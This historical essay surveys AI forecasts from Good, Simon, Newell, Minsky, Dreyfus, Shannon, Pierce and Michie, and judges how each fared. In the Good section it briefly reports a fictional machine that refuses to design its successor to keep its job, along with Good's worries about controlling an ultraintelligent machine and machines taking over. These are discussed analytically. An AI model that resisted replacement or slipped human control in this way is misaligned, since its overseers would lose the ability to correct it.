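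It may also be impossible to build a brain much better than the best human ones. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good considered that a brain above a certain size might become unmanageable, as businesses and countries can, and so "mentally unbalanced", which would explain why evolution has not made people cleverer. He preferred more ordinary explanations, that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise and that a larger head would make people top-heavy. On these explanations the limit would not apply to a machine, which is not made of neurons and does not have to carry its brain in a head.

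The inference that a generally brilliant machine could design better machines has a different weakness. Thousands of people work together to design a computer, and a machine could surpass each of them without surpassing all of them together. Good's 1962 essay contains the beginnings of a reply. He pointed out that machines could exchange information directly and act as one, while human committees depend on the "slow medium of speech". This reply works if there are many machines, but less well if there is only one that has cost $500 million.

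Design also takes more than thought. In the same anthology, an editorial note after Good's essay warned that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The note's example, psychical research, is weak, but an engineer who has to build a factory before testing a new chip does face a delay. The best answer to this objection comes from Good's 1951 review. If existing hardware could support much better programs, a machine could improve its successors without waiting for a factory.

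Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would follow is harder to defend. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor. If each later design takes half as long as the one before, an infinite number of them would be finished within four years. If each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements have already been made, the first five take 62 years. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion. Good's premises do not establish which would happen, so he was not justified in saying "unquestionably". A defender can reasonably reply that the process need not go on forever, because a few quick rounds might change the world. But how quick the rounds would be is an empirical question, and evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research has only recently begun to accumulate.

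Good raised the possibility that a machine would refuse to design a better one, as in a science fiction story where the machine does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

The proviso about docility is the weakest part, because people are to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but could rely on its answer only if they already had reason to trust it. The film-maker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book, that people who quote the passage often leave this proviso out. Elsewhere Good proposed giving the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not explain how to do this. He also proposed putting a single machine under the control of the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines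 would meet and decide to merge. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

### The ceiling, the dangers and a late change of mind

In the 1962 essay Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that needs a huge memory and a modicum of intelligence. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it "uninspired by gifted human standards". Any explosive progress would have to come from specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling, the same phrase he had used of the artificial brain in 1959. A critic of the chatbots of 2023 could have used his description of the ceiling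 almost unchanged. That description fits poorly with the IBM report, where he had doubted that a machine well below the critical size would be really useful at all.

Good saw the danger from the beginning, writing in the IBM report that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The 1965 paper nevertheless opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." A little further on, Good concedes that the human race might become redundant. By 1970 he was suggesting starting an association to deal with the dangers.

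The evidence that Good later changed his mind comes from one document, a biographical note he wrote in the third person when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. According to Barrat, nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009. In the passage Barrat prints, Good says he wrote the opening sentence of the 1965 paper during the Cold War and now suspects that "extinction" should replace "survival" in it. He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

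Barrat is not reliable on every detail. For example, he dates Good's work on the perceptron to 1960, a year after IBM had printed the lecture. But he quotes the note at length and explains how he got it, and it fits what Good had been writing since 1959, so there is little reason to doubt it. Good had changed his view of which outcome was more likely, but "suspects" is a cautious word, and he gives neither a probability nor a new date in the quoted passage.

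## Simon, Newell and Minsky: the American forecasts of 1957 to 1970

American researchers shared Good's optimism, and they had working programs to support it. Their field got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which sought funding for a workshop at Dartmouth College. Four men wrote it: John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They conjectured that any feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They proposed that ten men spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems.

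Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge the proposal very wrong, because every task in it proved much harder than its authors supposed. That is a little severe, since its four authors had promised only progress. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell brought to the workshop a program, written elsewhere, that could already find proofs in logic. Armstrong and colleagues also think the proposal deserved trust at the time, because its authors knew computers at first hand and had divided the problem sensibly. But the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, about one fourteen-thousandth of what Turing thought the imitation game might need. A machine of that size could match a person only if most of the brain's processing were wasted.

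### Four forecasts for 1967

Simon, an economist and political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, was far more specific. On 14 November 1957 he addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it
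- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

Simon also made a broader claim without a date. He said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is the only part of the talk that amounts to a forecast of AGI.

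Simon based his confidence on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. People can state a well-structured problem in numbers and solve it by a known procedure. A problem may be ill-structured because it depends on words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy, or because its goal is vague, as when someone judges the quality of an educational system. He thought that most of a firm's important decisions were ill-structured, and that computers could now begin to work on them with heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. His examples in the extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) include a program that learned to tell two printed characters apart, one that designed small electric motors and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers".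 He warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few".

The mathematician Richard Bellman was scornful of Simon and Newell's predictions. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958) opens with advice for anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell replied in their own *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summarising his complaint as a charge that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Bellman also objected that they said machines think but didn't explain what they meant by "think". According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon and Newell answered that they meant exactly what the word means when applied to people.

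Bellman was right that the predictions were incorrect. None of the four had come true by November 1967.

### Chess

When the ten years ended, the best chess program was about as good as a modest club player. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, almost thirty years late. In an online post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) objected that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a world championship. The match was also not for an official title. A stricter judge might say the forecast came true only in 2006, when the program Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

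Deep Blue played differently from the chess program that Simon wrote with Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw in the 1950s, which imitated people by pursuing goals and considering only a few moves. Their program played badly. Simon told Stewart (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, that a ten-year-old had beaten it, though "a pretty bright one". He also said that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities at once. Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes.

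Simon nevertheless thought that knowledge explained more of the victory than speed did. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata point out that IBM had only doubled the machine's speed since Kasparov beat it in 1996. Deep Blue had four or five moves to follow up at each turn after discarding the rest, so looking one turn further ahead would take four or five times as much work, and doubling the speed gained only a fraction of a turn. Yet the grandmasters who watched found its play much improved. This is a good argument about what changed in a year, but it does not explain how the machine was strong enough to trouble Kasparov in 1996, when it was already searching far more positions than any person could.

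### Mathematics

Simon and Newell brought a program called the Logic Theorist to Dartmouth. It proved theorems that Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had already proved in *Principia Mathematica*. Its makers named it as co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, but the journal rejected it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, but they had devised the argument themselves.

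The first good candidate for the theorem Simon predicted came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Because people had proposed the conjecture, the result fits Simon's forecast only if "discover and prove" can mean finding the first proof of a known conjecture. The forecast also required an important theorem, and few mathematicians outside algebra and logic would have called this one important.

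AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. In 2025 some reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the people who set Olympiad problems already know the answers. In February 2026 a project called First Proof tried a test closer to research. Eleven mathematicians contributed problems from their own work and posted proofs that stayed encrypted until the test was over. Daniel Spielman, one of the experts behind the project, told Scientific American that almost all the papers about such uses of AI came from the companies that make the models, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement". First Proof was a fairer test, but its problems were lemmas, minor results used to prove larger ones, so even a perfect score would not have fulfilled Simon's forecast of an "important" theorem.

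The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Anthropic would certainly be important if it survives checking. But a mathematician worked on it with the model, and Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, so a strict reader could still deny that a computer discovered the theorem. Simon's forecast came true 29 years late on the lenient reading, but probably not before 2026 on a stricter one, and that date depends on independent mathematicians confirming AI companies' claims.

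### Music and psychology

It is nearly impossible to say when, if ever, Simon's forecast about music came true, because he did not say which critics, or how many, had to be convinced. A competent judge had already told him that the music composed by ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was "aesthetically interesting". In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. That shows the program could imitate Bach well, but not that critics valued its music for its own sake.

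Many quotations make the psychology forecast look stronger than it is by leaving out the end of the sentence. The full forecast allowed a theory to be either a program or a statement in words about how a program behaves, so a description of memory in terms of storage and retrieval might have counted.

Even so, psychologists were slow to adopt the idea. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which was sympathetic to it, was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. In 1965–66 the center's computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went on debugging and maintenance. At Simon's own university, most of the psychologists he tried to recruit from 1961 onwards "did not become believers". Psychologists accepted the idea in the late 1970s, once they had personal computers in their laboratories. By about 1980 the forecast was arguably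 true of research on thinking and memory, if verbal theories count. It has never been true of psychology as a whole, because many theories of personality or social behaviour have nothing to do with programs.

When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for a reference in 1998, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He deserves credit for saying that computers could do these things when many people thought they never would, but he was wrong about how soon. He had based his ten-year estimate on the speed of research in the field, and he had been writing such programs for only about two years.

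### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This is one of the most quoted AI forecasts. Writers who take it from a 1965 reprint sometimes give the deadline as 1985 instead of 1980, but the forecast was wrong by either date.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level machine intelligence. In the same passage as his forecast, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that involve handling rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some problem solving and face-to-face services.

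But a person can have a comparative advantage in work that a machine does better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can either do 100 pages of accounts or move two loads of earth, while a person can do one page or move one load. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 50 pages of accounts for each load it moves, while the person gives up only one. If there are too few machines to do everything, it makes sense to have the person move the earth.

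Simon's economic argument therefore does not weaken his claim about what machines could do. He introduced that claim with the word "technologically" before turning to which jobs would be worth automating. The context does show that he was not forecasting HLMI, which requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than people. His sentence is best read as a forecast of something close to AGI, including physical work. The forecast was badly wrong, since in 1980 no machine could do more than a small part of the work that people did.

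His guess about which jobs would remain was better. It is still hard to build machines that work in rough, unpredictable places, and his mention of earth-moving shows he had noticed this in 1960.

### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In his January 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky wrote that people were "on the threshold of an era" that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate. He immediately added that his purpose was not to guess about the future. He also wrote that a visitor from another planet would find only a few machines doing anything intellectual, such as proving "rather undistinguished" theorems or occasionally beating their designers at a game.

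Minsky went further elsewhere that year, saying that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime" and that he believed Simon agreed. Minsky was 33 and lived until 2016. No machine had surpassed people in general intelligence by then, but he had said only that machines "may" do so, which makes the forecast hard to count as a failure. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung phone did arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. The phone had no general intelligence either, so the machines of 1961 lacked more than speed.

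By 1967 Minsky no longer hedged. In a textbook on the theory of computation, he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then computers could play chess at the highest level, but they could not reliably follow a children's story or hold a conversation. Of Minsky's own published statements, this one failed most clearly, because he gave a rough date and expressed high confidence.

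### The Life magazine quotation

Brad Darrach attributed a much more extreme forecast to Minsky in *Life* in November 1970. In an article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this timetable somewhat wishful, and that many said "give us 15 years".

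Minsky denied having said it. Two histories of AI, by Daniel Crevier and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser cites, report that he objected as soon as the article appeared and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made the quotation up. The early denial is stronger evidence than the later one, because in 1970 the forecast had not yet failed. Muehlhauser did not have a copy of the rebuttal, so its contents are known only at second hand.

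Darrach called the robot "Shaky" and Alan Turing "Ronald", which shows carelessness but not that he invented quotations. He made a more serious mistake in claiming that Shakey, with suitable equipment, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth. According to Crevier, it could barely get along a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, though the team had never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computers. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He had reason to be angry about an embarrassing article, but his complaint is specific.

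The quotation also fits badly with what Minsky had published. Three years earlier he had estimated that the field would need a generation. If the quotation is accurate, he cut that estimate to less than a decade and left no other record of the change. I would therefore not count "three to eight years" as a forecast by Minsky. The "15 years" figure is no more reliable, since the same reporter attributed it to unnamed people.

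Minsky's denial of the quotation is believable, but his memory of having been cautious in 1970 is less so. In the 1997 interview he said that he had believed in "realism", which he summed up with McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981, and it is hard to reconcile with Minsky's conviction in 1967 that the problem would be mostly solved within a generation.

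### Why they were confident

In January 1956 Simon told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over the Christmas holiday, according to his obituary in The New York Times (2001). A year or two later they had the General Problem Solver, which was not limited to logic. It compared its present state with its goal, picked out a difference and looked for a tool to reduce it. If the goal was to reach an airport 20 miles away, for example, it would choose a taxi to cover the distance, then treat getting the taxi as a new problem, which it could solve by telephoning.

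This looked like a general method for solving problems. McCorduck recalls in *Allen Newell*, from *This Could Be Important*, that the two programs seemed to confirm a belief as old as Aristotle, that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. If so, researchers had already started on the hardest part of building a machine with human-level intelligence.

Chess mattered to the forecasters for the same reason. Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that the young researchers thought anyone who reached the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. The researchers expected to find a few general principles in the game that they could use elsewhere. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention the obvious objection that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else.

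Simon's own later research gave a better reason for doubt. He and William Chase showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A grandmaster placed about 25 pieces correctly and a weekend player six or seven. When the pieces were arranged at random, the grandmaster did hardly better than the weekend player. The grandmaster's advantage came from knowing familiar patterns. A machine with good general methods would therefore still lack most of what makes someone an expert, and people would have to supply that knowledge or find a way for the machine to learn it.

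The researchers also expected to find out soon how people think. Muehlhauser cites the historian Harvey Newquist, who wrote that most of them considered their ignorance of this a minor problem that they would overcome within years. Simon still believed in 1994 that thinking was "actually very straightforward", a matter of selective search and recognition. As evidence, he cited BACON, a 1970s program that rediscovered Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the sun and their periods of revolution. In three steps, it divided distance by period, divided the square of distance by period, and multiplied the two results, which gave a constant. But people had already chosen the two quantities that mattered, which may have been the harder part of the discovery.

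Armstrong and colleagues add that the Dartmouth group had a long record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, so it was natural to expect further success. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, and nothing yet showed that understanding an English sentence would be harder. The group could have suspected that researchers had solved the easy problems first. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pressed this objection in 1965.

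Minsky recognized one of the main obstacles in his 1961 survey, where he regretted that most interesting problems grow exponentially harder as they get larger. He put the number of possible paths through a game of chess at about 10^120 and wrote that better hardware alone could not cope with such numbers. The forecasters were counting on heuristics to keep the search small, and these had worked well on the small problems they had tried. Newell spent much of the rest of his career trying to overcome the inflexibility of the early programs. *Allen Newell* (National Academy of Sciences, 2024) traces this work over more than thirty years and describes it as still unfinished in his last book, published in 1990.

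## The doubters of the 1960s: Dreyfus, Shannon and Pierce

In 1965, the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation, published an attack on Simon's four forecasts for 1967. Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, wrote it. According to Brey (2001), RAND found him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, and asked him to evaluate the research led by Newell and Simon. Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic. According to the online encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer delayed the paper, then decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to withhold it.

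### Early success, then stagnation

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern across the field in which researchers had a dramatic early success, either on a simple task or by doing a complex one badly, and then saw diminishing returns.

Translation was Dreyfus's clearest case. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard had a mechanical dictionary working by 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation. They learned mainly that language was more complicated than anyone had suspected. By 1963 Oettinger himself called the outlook for high-quality automatic translation "grim". In chess, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board in 1956. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board. In 1962 Newell admitted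 that most of the problems of organising the General Problem Solver and similar programs were still unsolved.

Dreyfus also looked up forecasts whose dates had already passed. In 1957 Edwin Reifler, who worked on translation, expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel mocked this forecast in 1959, then passed on an estimate of five years for a reliable print reader, which was also wrong. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but machines were not doing so by 1963.

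Dreyfus chose these examples to make a point, so three failures out of three is not a fair measure of the field's accuracy. But the forecasts came from people who knew the work, covered only a few years and concerned tasks far easier than matching human intelligence. Bar-Hillel's case is the most telling, because he was already wary of optimism.

Some of the successes had also been overstated. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. He said the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found it in a history of mathematics, credited to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

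### The first-step fallacy

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a well-known collection of AI papers, defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

People now call this mistake the first-step fallacy. The phrase does not appear in the 1965 report, and Dreyfus later credited Bar-Hillel with it. By 1982 the phrase was familiar enough for a *Fortune* writer, quoted by Muehlhauser, to apply it to AI's past. The idea is certainly in Bar-Hillel's work on translation. He wrote that researchers had thought a working system was close because they had solved a large number of problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

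Bar-Hillel (1959) found a related error in an argument by Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation. Weaver had argued that a reader who sees enough of the words around an ambiguous word can tell which meaning is intended. Bar-Hillel agreed that intelligent readers can do this, but Weaver and almost everyone after him had assumed without argument that computers could too.

Spotting the fallacy does not show that the goal is out of reach. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 covered 120 feet, and sixteen years later two airmen flew nonstop across the Atlantic. Oettinger made a similar point in his preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), the book that grew out of the report. He wrote that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when it might be a normal part of overcoming great difficulties. To show that AI's early successes would not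 lead to the goal, Dreyfus needed a reason to think that the remaining problems differed in kind from the ones researchers had solved.

### What the programs lacked

His reason was that people avoid these problems by means the programs did not have. Dreyfus described three of them.

Dreyfus called one human ability "fringe consciousness". Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, who said he noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through the possible moves. A program could imitate the second step, which Dreyfus called "counting out". But the player had found the rook because the position as a whole drew his attention to it, not by checking every piece in turn. His awareness of the position was like that of someone who looks at the front of a familiar house and is dimly aware of the rooms behind.

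People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a program that planned a proof by ignoring inessential details. But before the program started, they had sorted its twelve operations into eight that mattered and four that did not. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs an exact distance. Dreyfus borrowed his best example from Bar-Hillel. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, readers who come to "the box was in the pen" know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big boxes and fountain pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and he called the idea of giving a computer a universal encyclopedia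 "utterly chimerical".

This was a good diagnosis of the programs of the day, which relied on facts and rules that people had written down, and nobody could write down enough of them. But Bar-Hillel was wrong about imaginable programs, since today's chatbots handle his sentence easily. Training on text gave them much of the knowledge a human reader has, without anyone listing the sizes of pens. With that knowledge, they can work out the meaning from the neighbouring words, as Weaver proposed. Bar-Hillel had allowed for this possibility when he wrote that only machines able to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever translate consistently well.

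### Chess and the "digital computer"

Dreyfus went on to argue that AI faced a permanent limit and was probably close to it. A chess program has to discard most lines of play to keep its search manageable, and some of the discarded lines will contain winning moves. He concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He also thought that a program could not define "danger" well. Whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including which other pieces are in danger, so a sufficiently refined definition would be circular.

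Dreyfus was right that no program would be chess champion by 1967, but that year an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him, and today no human player can compete with the best programs. His argument fails because a machine with blind spots loses only to an opponent who can find them, and people have more blind spots. Deep Blue also looked so far ahead that it could rely on fairly crude definitions of danger.

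Later programs came closer to Dreyfus's description of human play. Wollowski (2024), in a set of lecture slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, evaluates positions by pattern recognition. It uses a neural network to pick promising moves and then searches their consequences, which is close to what Dreyfus said a chess player does. Wollowski judges that neural networks now outperform people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation, the exception being problem solving. That overrates machine translation, and the exception already looks dated after recent results in mathematics.

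AlphaGo Zero runs on digital hardware, and Dreyfus repeatedly wrote that a "digital computer" could not do such things. Muehlhauser calls this sloppy language. He thinks Dreyfus meant a digital computer programmed by the methods of the time, with explicit symbols and rules, and notes that others used the term just as narrowly.

Parts of Dreyfus's report support this reading. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, because the brain obeys the laws of physics and a computer can solve the equations. But he dismissed the idea in practice, since nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He also wrote that in the long run people should think of "non-digital automata". In his 1972 book, he allowed that people might make an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being, and said the interesting question was whether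 they could do it with a digital computer. He seems to have meant the digital computer itself at least some of the time, and in those cases he was wrong.

Dreyfus had considered having a computer follow explicit steps like those that people report, or having it reproduce the physics of the brain in full. He missed the intermediate option of simulating a greatly simplified network of neurons and letting it learn. The report does not discuss Rosenblatt's perceptron, though Good had assessed it for IBM six years earlier. In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and his brother gave this approach proper credit, describing early AI as a rivalry between researchers who used logic and researchers who used statistics and saw their work as "idealized, holistic neuroscience".

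### The replies

Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously, according to Brey. The longest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, in the memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert said that the memo had to be long to show that Dreyfus's errors were "not occasional". Two consecutive headings are "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus". Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that none could.

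Papert's main charge is fair when applied to chess and to Bar-Hillel's pen. He was also right to attack Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess. Dreyfus admitted that the difference between the two games "need not be absolute", but in practice he treated it as a difference in kind. Faster machines and better programs have since shown that it was a difference of degree.

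None of this defends the forecasts, since Simon could still be wrong about 1967 even if Papert was right about what was possible. Papert also mentions that people had told him not to bother refuting "defamatory charges against Simon", because others really had made false claims about achievements in AI. That is a poor excuse for being unfair to Simon, but it suggests that some of the people Papert talked to agreed with Dreyfus that AI's achievements had been exaggerated.

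Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly responded to the report, and that those who did often misrepresented it in ways that could be checked against the original. Oettinger wrote in 1972 that they had "simply shouted loud", when they should have used what was correct in the report and corrected Dreyfus on the rest. The relationship was not entirely hostile. In the book, Dreyfus thanked Papert as one of the readers who had made it harder to dismiss.

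### Shannon and Pierce

Doubt had already come from inside the field. At a 1961 MIT panel on what computers should be doing, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, resisted the higher hopes of McCarthy and Minsky. Shannon, who spoke after him, agreed that computers did long numerical calculations easily but had unusual difficulty with pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He also told the panel that a friend had charted computer scientists by how far they believed machines could think, and had placed him a little to the believers' side of the centre.

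In the remarks that Muehlhauser reprints, Shannon compared the computers of 1961 with the brain. One wrong connection would usually make a computer malfunction, while the brain's wiring looked rather random and many of its parts could fail without a complete breakdown. Computers mostly did one small operation at a time, but a large fraction of the brain's neurons were active at once. Shannon inferred that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages "may require a different type of computer". Each function of such a computer would be spread over many components, so no single component would have a simple, easily described job.

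Dreyfus quoted this in support but strengthened Shannon's "may", writing that such machines "must be, as Shannon suggests, entirely different from present digital computers". Shannon had also told the panel that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, if someone could describe the brain in full detail.

Neural networks fit Shannon's description well. A large one stores what it has learned in billions of connection strengths, and usually nobody can say what any one of them is for. Small amounts of damage tend to do little harm. But the network is a program run on chips in which each transistor still does a simple job, so spreading function across the network did not require a new type of component. Shannon was partly right about the hardware, since these chips, like the brain, work in parallel. He worried that such a system would be very difficult to invent.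 Training made this easier, because the system's makers do not have to work out what each connection should do.

In 1963 Shannon also wrote that simulating networks of neurons had a "long-range future", but that he expected few spectacular results within a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Simulated networks then had at most a few thousand neurons, compared with the ten billion he attributed to the brain. He was right, as there were no spectacular results by 1983. Later ones owed more to better training methods, more data and faster chips than to neurophysiology.

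Pierce was right about the near term too. In 1966 he chaired a committee that advised the US government on machine translation. It found that no one had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for such projects.

### Whether an outsider could have known better

Armstrong and colleagues find the report remarkably prescient and think Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. But they also believe people in 1965 would have been justified in finding it implausible, because Dreyfus had no particular expertise in AI, he contradicted those who did, and most predictions by outsiders are wrong. They think the computer scientists should at least have accepted that some of the report might be correct, and then watched whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued. Muehlhauser guesses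 that he would have found the report compelling at the time, but says he can never know, because he read it after fifty more years of AI.

An outsider could have checked much of Dreyfus's case without trusting him, though both assessments put a lot of weight on his trustworthiness. The three years in Gelernter's forecast had passed, and anyone could look up Pappus in a library. Bar-Hillel, Oettinger and Newell, who reported the worst difficulties, had good reason to want the work to succeed. A careful reader could have concluded that forecasts of ten or twenty years had little support.

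Almost none of this evidence existed for that reader to find in November 1957, when Simon made his four forecasts, and little of it existed in 1960, when he made his twenty-year forecast. Most of it was in print by 1963. Minsky had the least excuse, because he made his confident forecast in 1967, after both Dreyfus's report and the findings of Pierce's committee.

Readers could not learn from Dreyfus how long AGI would take. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 1985, made up of 40% by hand-written rules and 10% by some other method. If Dreyfus then convinced them that rules would never be enough, those 40 chances in 100 would drop out, leaving 10 in 60, or about 17%. That is a large fall, but the new figure depends entirely on the odds they had already given to other methods, and Dreyfus had no evidence about how soon those might work.

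## Donald Michie, the poll of 1972 and the Lighthill report

Dreyfus and his opponents argued over forecasts by a few prominent people. The earliest known survey of a larger group dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists answered questions about the future of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing and Good at Bletchley, published the results. He directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh, which he had founded five years earlier with the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins.

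### What Michie expected

Michie (1973) printed the poll at the end of *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article about his own research aims. He wanted a laboratory program that could form its own picture of its surroundings, plan from that picture, keep checking the surroundings as it acted, recover from failures, cope with mess, accept new goals and learn from experience. By this standard, the software that guided Apollo to the moon was not intelligent, because its programmers had prepared a routine for every probable situation. A trip to the tobacconist would be a harder test, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

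Each of the seven abilities already existed in some experimental system. Michie wrote that complete programs, "at the most primitive level", now seemed "not very far off", a forecast too vague to score. He gave no date for raising them to near-human performance.

Michie had good reasons to be cautious. He thought that learning general rules from examples was the most important of the abilities and also the least understood. He had also learned from working on robots that people misjudge what is hard. He wrote that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way about and using their hands, after practising for most of their waking life, and so they assume that these things are simple.

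### The answers

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, printed the poll's results as a table, from which Muehlhauser takes his percentages. Of those who answered, 27% expected computing systems with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them later than that. (Rounding brings the total to 101.)

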